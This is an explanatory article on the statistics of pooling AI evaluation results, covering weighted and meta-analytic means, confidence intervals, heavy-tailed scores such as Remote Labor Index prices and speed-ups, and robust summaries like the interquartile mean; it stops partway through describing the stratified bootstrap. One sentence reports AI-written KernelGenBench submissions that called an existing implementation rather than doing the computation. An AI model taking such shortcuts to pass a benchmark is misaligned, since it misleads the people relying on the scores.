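# Pooling AI evaluation results with extreme scores, unpublished rubrics and selective reporting

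## What it means to pool AI evaluation results

Evaluators give an AI system tasks and score its performance. They then combine many such results into one number, called a pooled estimate. This may be an average over the questions of a test, an index over several tests, a safety grade, or a meta-analysis, which statistically combines separate studies. The results usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a metric for scoring performance on them. Companies now advertise models by their benchmark scores, and the scores also have legal uses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks, notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in determining which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

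Pooling is useful because one run of a model is a noisy measurement and one benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks. Medicine has the same problem with small trials. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) list greater precision as the first benefit of meta-analysis, but warn that it can also "mislead seriously". Three problems particularly concern AI evaluations: a few extreme scores that dominate an average, scoring instruments that outsiders cannot inspect, and results that somebody left out.

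### From one run to an index

Terminal-Bench-Science is a benchmark of 70 scientific tasks that an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) must carry out at a command line. It is one of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the rules for version 5.0.1 of the index. Suppose an agent tries one of the 70 tasks three times and succeeds twice.

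Here, automatic tests score each output 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. In other evaluations, a grader (a person, a program or another language model) applies a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. The rubric, grader, thresholds and rules for doubtful runs make up the scoring instrument, and a single rule in it can change a result substantially. In AutomationBench-AA, a set of simulated office workflows in the same index, an agent's score on a task is the share of objectives it completes, but it scores 0 if it breaks a guardrail. An agent that meets nine of ten objectives and breaks one guardrail therefore scores 0 instead of 0.9.

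Artificial Analysis then averages the three runs, so the task score is 0.67. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, also averages three runs of each of its 146 problems. For a separate test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis instead uses pass^5, which credits a task only if the model solves it in all five attempts. If a model solves a task in 80% of independent attempts, its average score is 0.80, its chance of solving the task in all five attempts is 0.33, and its chance of solving it at least once in five is above 0.999.

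The benchmark score is then the average of the 70 task scores, with equal weights. Equal weighting is itself a choice. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that it "implicitly" treats every item as equally valuable. The selection of tasks is also a choice. If a new model has improved on questions of a certain difficulty but the benchmark has few or none of them, the model's score will barely change. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes this case and another, in which a benchmark's mix of difficulties leads to a different conclusion about two models than the mix the evaluator cares about.

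The label on a benchmark score may also hide which tasks the score covers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) sorts reported scores into a hierarchy of metric, split (a part of a benchmark), benchmark, composite and family. Its example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test. Applying the hierarchy shows that this number is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, from Artificial Analysis.

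At the top level, the Artificial Analysis index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15 percentage points of the science share, so the agent's two successes in three runs are worth 0.14 points on the 100-point index. CritPt, the other science benchmark, has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, the same weight as HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. One CritPt problem therefore moves the index by 0.25 points and one HLE-Diamond question by 0.01, a 25-fold difference due only to the lengths of the two tests.

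An index also needs a common scale. Normalising scores means rescaling them, usually to a range from 0 to 1, so that results in different units can be averaged. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings, which (as in chess) express how often one competitor beats another. Artificial Analysis converts them using clamp((Elo − 500)/2000), where "clamp" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 1100 becomes 0.30. At the benchmark's 15% weight, those 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1000 instead, they would add 1.5. The choice of scale, like the weight, changes how much a benchmark affects the index, and readers who look only at the weights will miss this.

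How questions are divided into benchmarks also affects a pooled result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to average benchmark scores, notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight, even though no answers have changed. Compilers also revise the weights they choose. In version 4.3 of its index, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave agents and general ability 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each.

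### Weights, standard errors and studies

All of these averages are cases of one formula, the weighted mean:

weighted mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is a result and wᵢ is its weight. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the ordinary mean. People who compile an index set the weights by how important they judge each result to be. Meta-analysts more often set them by precision, which requires the standard error of each result, meaning the standard deviation the estimate would have if the same measurement were repeated many times.

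*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's n questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error of the average score is then the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, or √(p(1−p)/n) for pass-or-fail questions with a pass rate p. A 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. A model that scores 80% on the 164 questions of HumanEval, a coding test, has an interval from about 74% to 86%. The same score on the 5,000 questions of MATH has an interval from about 79% to 81%.

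The usual formula for the standard error fails when questions come in groups. In the reading test DROP, several questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get them all wrong. Miller's correction for this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Extra runs help only up to a point, because they reduce the noise within each question but not the variation from which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly, a second run per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. An interval also does not cover every source of error. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, reports intervals that account for which tasks were sampled, and states that they leave out uncertainty about the judge and the criteria.

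When standard errors are available, inverse-variance weighting gives each study the weight wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ². Deeks and colleagues distinguish two basic models, without recommending one for all cases. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same quantity and that results differ only because of sampling error. A random-effects model lets the true effect differ between studies and estimates the average and spread of those effects. The random-effects weights are 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²), where τ² is the estimated variance of the true effects.

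Suppose that three invented studies ask how many percentage points a new prompting method adds to an agent's success rate.

| | Gain (standard error) | Equal weights | Fixed-effect weights | Random-effects weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 10 (4) | 33% | 5% | 18% |
| Study B | 4 (2) | 33% | 19% | 35% |
| Study C | 1 (1) | 33% | 76% | 47% |
| Pooled gain | | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 95% interval | | 2.0 to 8.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | −0.4 to 7.7 |

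Under the fixed-effect model, the most precise study almost entirely determines the pooled result. The random-effects column uses the DerSimonian–Laird method, the simplest version, which estimates τ² as 8. Adding 8 to each squared standard error evens out the weights and widens the interval until it includes zero. The same three results therefore support the claim that the method helps under the fixed-effect model but are inconclusive under the random-effects model. Heterogeneity, or I², is the share of the variation between results beyond what sampling error would produce. Here it is 67%, which is evidence against a single common effect, though three studies are few to judge by.

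The arithmetic of pooling carries over to AI wherever several results measure the same thing. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) treated 126 configurations of coding agents as 126 studies and asked, among other things, whether agents that hit fewer errors fix more software issues. A lower error rate went with more fixes in 47 configurations and with fewer in 48. When effects split this way, their pooled average may be precise and still describe hardly any of the agents.

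Independent results and inverse-variance weighting do not carry over so well from medical meta-analysis to AI evaluation. Medical trials usually enrol different patients, but AI systems are tested repeatedly on the same items, so their results are not independent. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) counts its own 32 comparisons as one dataset because they share items and models. Inverse-variance weighting would also make little sense for an index. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test in the Artificial Analysis index, has 3,000 questions, while CritPt has 40. If both scores were 50% from one run each, inverse-variance weighting would give AA-Omniscience 75 times the weight of CritPt, only because knowledge questions are easy to write in large numbers.

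### Which question the number answers

No single set of weights is correct for every reader, because readers use pooled numbers to answer different questions. Suppose an agent works on ten office tasks. It saves one hour on each of eight tasks and 52 hours on the ninth, but on the tenth it deletes a folder that takes ten hours to restore. Someone who wants to know what happens on a typical task should look at the median, which is one hour saved. Someone who wants to know the agent's total value should use the mean, which is five hours saved per task, or 50 in all. A manager who worries about lost files needs the frequency of severe failures, which is one in ten. All three figures are correct. Distortion, in the sense useful here, is a mismatch between a number and the question someone uses it to answer.

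Even a plain accuracy score can refer to more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the questions in the test) from generalised accuracy (how well it would do on similar questions in general). The two need different confidence intervals, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) adds other quantities that a ranking might compare: success on a stated mix of tasks that differs from the test's, success as judged by a weak checker in place of an expert, and success at a given cost. An agent that ranks high on one of these can rank lower on another.

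An average safety score can also hide a failure in one category. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's language model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. If there were ten equally weighted categories, Beam could reach that average with 88.9% in every category, or with 98.8% in nine and zero in the tenth. The report covers biological, chemical and cyber risks in separate sections, and a reader interested in one of those risks needs to consult its section because the result can't be worked out from the average.

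### Three distortions, and how they combine

Extreme scores can pull the mean away from a typical result when the distribution is skewed (one tail is longer than the other, so the mean and median usually differ) or heavy-tailed (extreme values are common enough for a few of them to determine the mean or the variance). Pass rates are fairly safe because no task can score above 1. Quantities without a ceiling, such as time saved, money lost or the speed-up of a program, are more exposed. Ma and colleagues used ranks because their measures of agent behaviour included heavy-tailed counts and lengths spanning three orders of magnitude.

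An unpublished instrument is one whose rubric, grader or decision rules are not available to outsiders. Even if its scores are averaged correctly, outsiders cannot tell what they measure. Secrecy can have a good motive. Artificial Analysis, which raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% in version 4.3, cites preventing gaming as a reason for using private test sets. But public results are also hard to check, even when nobody meant to hide anything. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the limit on output length.

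Selective inclusion means reporting or pooling only some of the results obtained, when the choice is related to what they show. For example, a developer may publish the four benchmarks on which its model leads and omit the three on which it trails. The average of the four published scores would then be misleading about how good the model is, even if it was calculated correctly. A second evaluator could expose the omission, but there seldom is one. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their records had a result from only one party, either the developer (first-party) or someone else (third-party).

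These problems make one another worse. An evaluator might run an agent 100 times and record 60 successes, 25 clear failures and 15 failures that the test environment may have caused. The success rate is 60% if all runs count and 71% if the evaluator discards the 15 doubtful ones. Either rule can be defensible, and with a published rubric a reader can see which one applied and recompute the rate. Without one, a reader can't tell a discarded failure from a run that never took place, and so can't detect the selection.

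Selective reporting inflates an average more when the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose a developer measures the speed-up from an AI coding tool on five projects and gets 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The mean is 1.2, and reporting only the best two projects raises it to 1.35, a gain of an eighth. If the last score were 10.4 instead of 1.4, the mean of all five would be 3.0 and the mean of the best two 5.85, so the same omission would nearly double the reported mean. If the rules for timing the projects were also private, an outsider could not tell whether the 10.4 came from a remarkable tool or a flawed way of timing the work.

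## How a few extreme scores move an average

If each task is scored between 0 and 1, a single task can change the average of n tasks by at most 1/n, or 2 percentage points on a test of 50 tasks. Unbounded scores have no such limit. If an AI tool makes one program 500 times faster and leaves 49 others unchanged, the average speed-up is about 11 times.

### Where extreme scores come from

Many unbounded scores are ratios, and a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. A program's speed-up is its old running time divided by its new one, so a program that needs a sixtieth of the time scores 60. A slowdown can only push the score from 1 towards 0. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written kernels (low-level programs that carry out single operations on AI chips), gives the example of one test that runs at half speed and another that runs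 at double speed. The two changes cancel out, yet the ordinary mean of 0.5 and 2.0 is 1.25. *KernelGenBench* therefore uses the geometric mean for its main results.

The number of tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) used per success is also a ratio. In the same benchmark, the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3.5-27b, used 175 million tokens on 110 operations for NVIDIA chips and solved 88, or 2.0 million tokens per success. On chips from Iluvatar CoreX, it used 257 million tokens and solved 25, or 10.3 million per success. Total token use rose by about half, but tokens per success rose fivefold because there were fewer successes to divide by.

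Game scores can have the same weakness. Researchers who train agents on video games often rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1. This means dividing by the gap between the human's score and the random score. When that gap is tiny, an agent's rescaled score can be very large.

Amounts of money and time reach extreme values mainly because several factors multiply. A freelance project's price is its hours times its hourly rate, so a long project at a high rate can cost many times the usual price. Business profits can also compound, since early profits can pay for more stock. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* covers a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model's score is its final balance in dollars, averaged over five runs, so every extra $1,000 in the best run adds $200 to the score.

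Bounded scores limit the influence of any one question, but a large group of similar questions can still dominate an average. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the questions of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model responds to them, and measured how evenly each model performed across the groups. When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a reading test with fairly even performance, but it shifted on PubMedQA, a medical test, often by a statistically significant amount. They removed a larger share of questions from the uneven benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference.

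### A single project worth 15.6% of the total

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and browser games. Each project includes the professional's finished work, and 95% also include a price. The mean price is $632.60 and the median is $200. The most expensive project costs $22,500, which is 15.6% of the $143,991 total for all priced projects. Without it, the mean would fall to about $535, but the median would hardly change. Completion times are less concentrated. The longest project took 450 of the more than 6,000 total hours, which is at most 7.5%.

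The benchmark has a bounded score and an unbounded one. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. "Dollars earned" adds up the prices of those projects. The first results are below, with the number of completed projects calculated from the rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Dollars per completed project |
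|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| GPT-5 (computer use) | 0.8% | 2 | $858 | $429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | $105 |

Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 with computer use completed two, but they earned the same amount. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have had the lowest automation rate in the table and earned 13 times as much as Manus.

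Agents have improved a great deal since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best automation rate of 15.8%, or 38 projects, for the model Fable 5. It also found that success rates are no lower on projects that took humans longer. Since longer projects tend to cost more, a capable agent may well complete one of the very expensive ones. Completing the $22,500 project would add 0.4 percentage points to the agent's automation rate and 15.6 points to its share of the dollars.

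The expensive project should count for a lot when measuring how much of this particular bundle of work an agent can take over, because a client would pay that much for it. As a measure of how well agents do on freelance projects in general, though, the dollar figure depends heavily on whether one unusual project happened to enter the collection. It also depends on that project's price being right, and freelancers reported the prices themselves, with some estimating what it would cost to recreate the work. A 20% error in the largest price would change the total by $4,500, more than twice what the best of the first agents earned.

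A spending limit can cap a score that would otherwise have no upper bound. In the first round of RLI tests, producing an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, so the most expensive attempt cost at most 13 times the average. By comparison, the price of the most expensive project was 36 times the average project price.

### How one task decides a ranking

An invented example shows how one extreme score can affect a ranking. System A's speed-ups on ten tasks are 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 60. System B's speed-up is 3.0 on every task.

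| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten tasks | 7.31 | 3.0 |
| Mean without the last task | 1.46 | 3.0 |
| Median of ten tasks | 1.45 | 3.0 |
| Tasks on which it is faster | 1 | 9 |

A ranks first by the mean, although B is faster on nine of the ten tasks. The remaining task accounts for 82% of A's total. A would stay ahead with any score above 16.9 on that task, so its lead depends little on the outlier's exact size.

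The mean speed-up is also a poor guide to the time saved. If every task originally took an hour, A would finish all ten in 6.4 hours and B in 3.3. Going from double speed to 60 times the original speed saves only 29 minutes on a one-hour task, but it adds 58 to that task's speed-up. A would save more time than B only if the last task were much longer than the others. B is therefore the better choice for almost everyone except someone who runs that one kind of task all day.

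### How many tasks a log-normal score needs

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal quantity, because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend to be normally distributed. Mazeika and colleagues found that prices and completion times in RLI are both roughly log-normal.

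If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

(standard deviation / mean)² = exp(σ²) − 1

The mean exceeds the median because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are unequal steps in dollars. Starting from $200, a tenfold step up adds $1,800 and a tenfold step down removes only $180. The third formula gives the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the squared mean and measures the spread relative to the mean. Dividing the average of the squared values, exp(2μ + 2σ²), by the squared mean, exp(2μ + σ²), gives exp(σ²), and subtracting 1 gives the formula, exp(σ²) − 1.

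Because the standard error shrinks only with √n, an evaluator who wants it to be 10% of the mean needs (exp(σ²) − 1)/0.1² tasks.

| σ | Mean divided by median | Share of the total from the top 1% of tasks | Tasks needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 3% | 29 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 9% | 172 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 20% | 849 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 5,360 |

The required number of tasks grows very quickly with σ because σ² is in the exponent. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number by 31.

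A reader can estimate σ from a published mean and median, since σ = √(2 ln(mean/median)). For RLI prices this gives 1.52. The standard deviation is then about three times the mean, and with 228 priced projects the standard error of the mean price is about 20%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 900 projects. The $22,500 project fits this distribution reasonably well, since about one collection in five of this size would contain a project at least that expensive. A second collection of 228 projects could easily have a top price several times lower or higher.

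These task numbers are also somewhat optimistic, because a small standard error does not guarantee that the average follows a bell curve. At σ = 2, the average of 5,360 tasks still has a skewness of 5.7, compared with zero for a bell curve. If the test were repeated many times, most of the averages would fall below the true mean and a few would be far above it.

### When extra tasks help slowly or not at all

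A log-normal distribution has a finite mean and variance whatever σ is, so adding tasks eventually produces a stable average. A Pareto distribution offers no such guarantee. Above some minimum value m, the probability of exceeding x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 1, a score ten times larger is ten times rarer, so scores between 10 and 100 contribute as much to the mean as scores between 1 and 10, and so do scores between 100 and 1,000. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite when α is below 1, because each range then adds more than the last. When α is above 1, the contributions shrink fast enough to give a finite mean of αm/(α − 1).

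The same reasoning applies to the variance, which depends on squared scores. A score ten times larger has a square 100 times larger, but at a tail index of α = 2 such scores are 100 times rarer. Each tenfold range therefore contributes equally again, and the sum has no limit. The variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or below.

An evaluator can always compute a standard deviation from a test's scores, because the test has a finite number of tasks. If the underlying variance is infinite, however, that standard deviation tends to keep growing as tasks are added, so the usual standard error does not describe the uncertainty in the average. At α = 1.5, for example, the mean exists, but halving the typical error of the average takes eight times as many tasks instead of the usual four. At α = 1 or below, the average does not converge to a fixed value, however many tasks are added.

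It is hard to tell from a small benchmark which distribution applies. Log-normal and Pareto distributions differ most in the tail, and with 50 tasks, the top 2% of scores is a single task. In practice, budgets and time limits often make the distinction less important by cutting off the tail. An evaluator who averages costs without a limit should say so, since the average may then depend on how long the longest run was allowed to continue.

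### Why the usual confidence interval fails

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values with finite variance approximately follows a bell curve, whatever their distribution. When scores are skewed, this approximation may need a large sample, and nothing in a small sample that misses the tail indicates that it is too small.

System A's speed-ups show how this happens. Suppose a large pool of tasks in which A's ten scores are equally common, so the true mean is 7.31. An evaluator who draws only the nine ordinary scores gets a mean of 1.46 and an interval from 1.26 to 1.65. The interval is narrow because the nine scores are similar, but it is far below the true mean. An evaluator who draws all ten scores gets a mean of 7.31 and an interval from −4.2 to 18.8, which contains the true mean but is too wide to be useful and includes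 negative speed-ups, which are impossible. Samples that underestimate the mean therefore also look the most precise.

This error is also common, because the chance that ten random draws from this pool all miss the score of 60 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true mean at most 65% of the time. An evaluator would need 29 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one extreme score. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, does not solve this problem because it cannot produce a score that the sample lacks.

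Recent work on language models shows that such intervals can fail even when scores are bounded. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions. For each of 100 randomly drawn true accuracies, they generated 200 results at every test size and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and shorter tests had lower rates. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely.

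Confidence intervals based on the standard error fail most visibly at extreme scores. If a model answers all 20 questions of a test correctly, its scores do not vary, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the result, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Both give a range from about 84% to 100% here. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every test size. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends did not work on small tests.

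Bowyer and colleagues' disagreement with Miller is narrow. They accept that the theorem works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and they decline to name a number of questions below which it always fails. Their simulations cover only bounded scores, where a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions is modest. The Wilson interval applies only to proportions, so it can't be used for scores measured in dollars or speed-ups.

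A confidence interval is easy to calculate for a proportion. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives none for the automation rate, but the Wilson formula gives a range of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5's 38 successes in 240 projects. Publishing such intervals would matter for rankings as well as for single scores. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

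### Checks a reader can make

The most direct check is to leave out one task at a time and recompute the average. With n tasks and a score of x on the omitted one, the new mean is (n × mean − x)/(n − 1). For a ranking, the reader repeats this for every task and notes whether the order changes. In the ten-task example, it changes only when the score of 60 is left out. Without individual scores, the reader can still test the most influential task from a published total and maximum, as with the RLI prices.

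This check can miss a pair of extreme scores, because removing one leaves the other in the average. If System A had also scored 60 on its ninth task, its mean would be 13.1, and leaving out either extreme would still give 7.9, well above B's 3.0. Leaving out both would give 1.4, below B's mean. It is therefore worth also removing the top two or three scores together. Doing so helps show what the result depends on, but permanently deleting the inconvenient tasks would introduce a new selection problem.

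Plotting scores on a logarithmic scale helps distinguish a long tail from an isolated value. Log-normal scores form a roughly symmetrical hump on such a plot. System A's first nine scores lie within a factor of two of one another, but a 30-fold gap separates them from the last. Such a gap is a reason to inspect the run for a timing error or a shortcut. In one setting of KernelGenBench, for example, Zang and colleagues rejected 30 submissions, some of which called an existing implementation instead of doing the calculation themselves. A logarithmic scale cannot show zeros or losses, so the reader has to count those separately.

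The quickest check is to compare the mean with the median, often using only published figures. The mean is five times the median for System A and about three times for RLI prices. A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence that there are no extreme scores, because the sample may have missed them. The nine ordinary speed-ups have a mean of 1.46 and a median of 1.4, and leaving out any one of them changes little, so an evaluator with only those scores could run every check and find nothing wrong.

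## Summaries that resist extreme scores, and what they hide

System A's lead over system B came from a single score of 60. Instead of deleting such a score by hand, an evaluator can use a robust summary, which applies the same rule to every set of scores and limits how far a few scores can move the result. Each rule does this by ignoring some of the information in the scores, so the choice between rules depends on which information the reader can do without.

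### Averages that limit the extremes

The median is the middle score after sorting, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number of them. For A it is (1.4 + 1.5)/2 = 1.45. The sizes of the other scores hardly matter. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that zero scores on nearly half the tasks would leave the median unchanged.

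A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest of n sorted scores and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k)

Dropping one score at each end removes A's 1.1 and its 60, and the other eight average 1.50. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops 25% at each end. A quarter of ten scores is two and a half, so the third score from each end counts half:

IQM = (0.5 × 1.2 + 1.3 + 1.4 + 1.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.8) / 5 = 1.46

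The geometric mean keeps every score but averages the logarithms:

geometric mean = exp((1/n) Σ ln xᵢ)

The geometric mean reduces the influence of an extreme score but doesn't limit it. The 60 still raises A's geometric mean from 1.43 to 2.08, and a score above about 2,370 on that task would put A ahead of B. With the ordinary mean, 16.9 was enough. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark of software optimisation, gives the example of two tests with speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000. Their geometric mean is 10, although one test now runs at a tenth of its old speed. The geometric mean also needs positive scores, since a single zero makes the result zero.

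The geometric mean's main advantage for ratios is that the choice of baseline does not matter. If one program is twice as fast as another in one case and half as fast in a second, as in the KernelGenBench example, the arithmetic mean of the speed ratios is 1.25 whichever program is the baseline, so each appears faster than the other. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of AI-written software fixes, uses the geometric mean because it gives 1 either way.

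*GSO* prefers the harmonic mean, n / Σ(1/xᵢ), which penalises slowdowns heavily and almost ignores large speed-ups. For A it is 1.56, which means that if each of the ten tasks originally took an hour, A would need 10 / 1.56 ≈ 6.4 hours for all of them. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) compares the three means by calculating how much two programs must both speed up to raise the mean as much as doubling the speed of just one. The answer is 50% for the arithmetic mean, about 40% for the geometric and about 30% for the harmonic.

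### Shortfalls, wins and whole distributions

Other summaries do not average the scores themselves. The optimality gap measures how far a system falls short of a target γ, and gives no credit for exceeding it:

optimality gap = (1/n) Σ max(0, γ − xᵢ)

The probability of improvement is the chance that system X beats system Y on a randomly chosen task. With M tasks it is:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

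To estimate each term, an evaluator compares every run of X on task m with every run of Y and counts ties as half a win. A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every level τ, the share of scores above it:

profile(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / (number of scores)

For scores that cannot be negative, the area under this curve is the mean, and the curve crosses 50% at the median. Rank aggregation replaces each task's scores with the systems' ranks on that task, then combines the ranks, most simply by adding them.

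| Summary | A | B | Question it answers | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.45 | 3.0 | What happens on a typical task? | The size of all but the middle scores |
| Trimmed mean (10%) | 1.50 | 3.0 | What is the average apart from the extremes? | The size of the trimmed scores |
| IQM | 1.46 | 3.0 | What is the average of the middle half? | How good the best quarter is and how bad the worst |
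| Geometric mean | 2.08 | 3.0 | By what factor do scores typically change? | Absolute amounts, such as hours saved |
| Optimality gap, γ = 2 (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0 | How far is the system from a target? | Everything above the target |
| Probability of improvement over the other | 0.1 | 0.9 | How often does it win? | The size of each win |
| Profile at τ = 2.5 | 10% | 100% | What share of scores exceeds this level? | Which tasks the scores came from |
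| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | 19 | 11 | Which order do most tasks support? | The size of every difference |

B ranks first in every row, whereas A ranked first by the ordinary mean. In the profile, however, B ranks first only below τ = 3, because B has no scores above that level and A still has its score of 60. When two curves cross like this, neither system is better at every level.

### One hundred runs per game

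The IQM became popular in AI research largely through the work of Agarwal and colleagues, who studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each game. In most earlier papers, researchers trained an algorithm three or five times per game, averaged the scores within each game and reported the median of those averages.

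Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game, producing 2,600 scores per algorithm. They then repeatedly drew a few runs at random from the 100 to see what a team with a smaller budget might have published. The medians varied so much from draw to draw that some published comparisons were doubtful. For example, the full set of runs suggested that DER may be better than OTR, although published figures had put OTR ahead.

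Researchers had adopted the median because a single extreme score can dominate the mean. On a longer benchmark with 55 Atari games and 200 million frames of play, two algorithms had rescaled scores above 50 on James Bond, where human level is 1. One score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, so an agent that learned nothing about the other 54 would still have a mean score close to human level.

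The median resists extreme scores, but reducing its uncertainty to a useful level took 50 to 100 runs per game, more than most research groups can do. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. The median needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The IQM needed far fewer because it averages the middle half of the scores, while the median depends on only one or two games.

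Medians from few runs are biased as well as noisy, so they are wrong on average. Suppose a benchmark has three games. Two of them always give an agent 0.4 and 0.9, and the third gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 0.4 when the third game gives 0 and 0.9 when it gives 1. It averages 0.65 because noise changes which game is in the middle. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, about 36% of SPR's lead over DrQ. Between 3 and 100 runs, the difference was 0.05 for the median but only 0.006 for the IQM.

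CURL's published lead over DER had another cause. Its developers evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score, whereas most papers reported the score at the end. If ten evaluations have independent, normally distributed noise, the best of them is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the agent learned nothing between evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results. When they used final scores for both, their evidence strongly favoured DER. A robust summary would not have prevented this mistake, because the IQM of a set of maximum scores is still too high.

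The figure of 50 to 100 runs does not apply directly to language models, because each run in this study meant training a new agent. Developers usually train a large language model once, and evaluators repeat only the test, so their runs vary for different reasons and by different amounts. The bias still affects any median of noisy task averages.

### The stratified bootstrap

Because a research group can seldom afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every summary. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, takes the N runs of each task and proceeds as follows:

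1. For each task separately, draw N scores at random from its N runs. The same run may come up more than once.
2. Compute the summary, such as the IQM, from all the scores drawn.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
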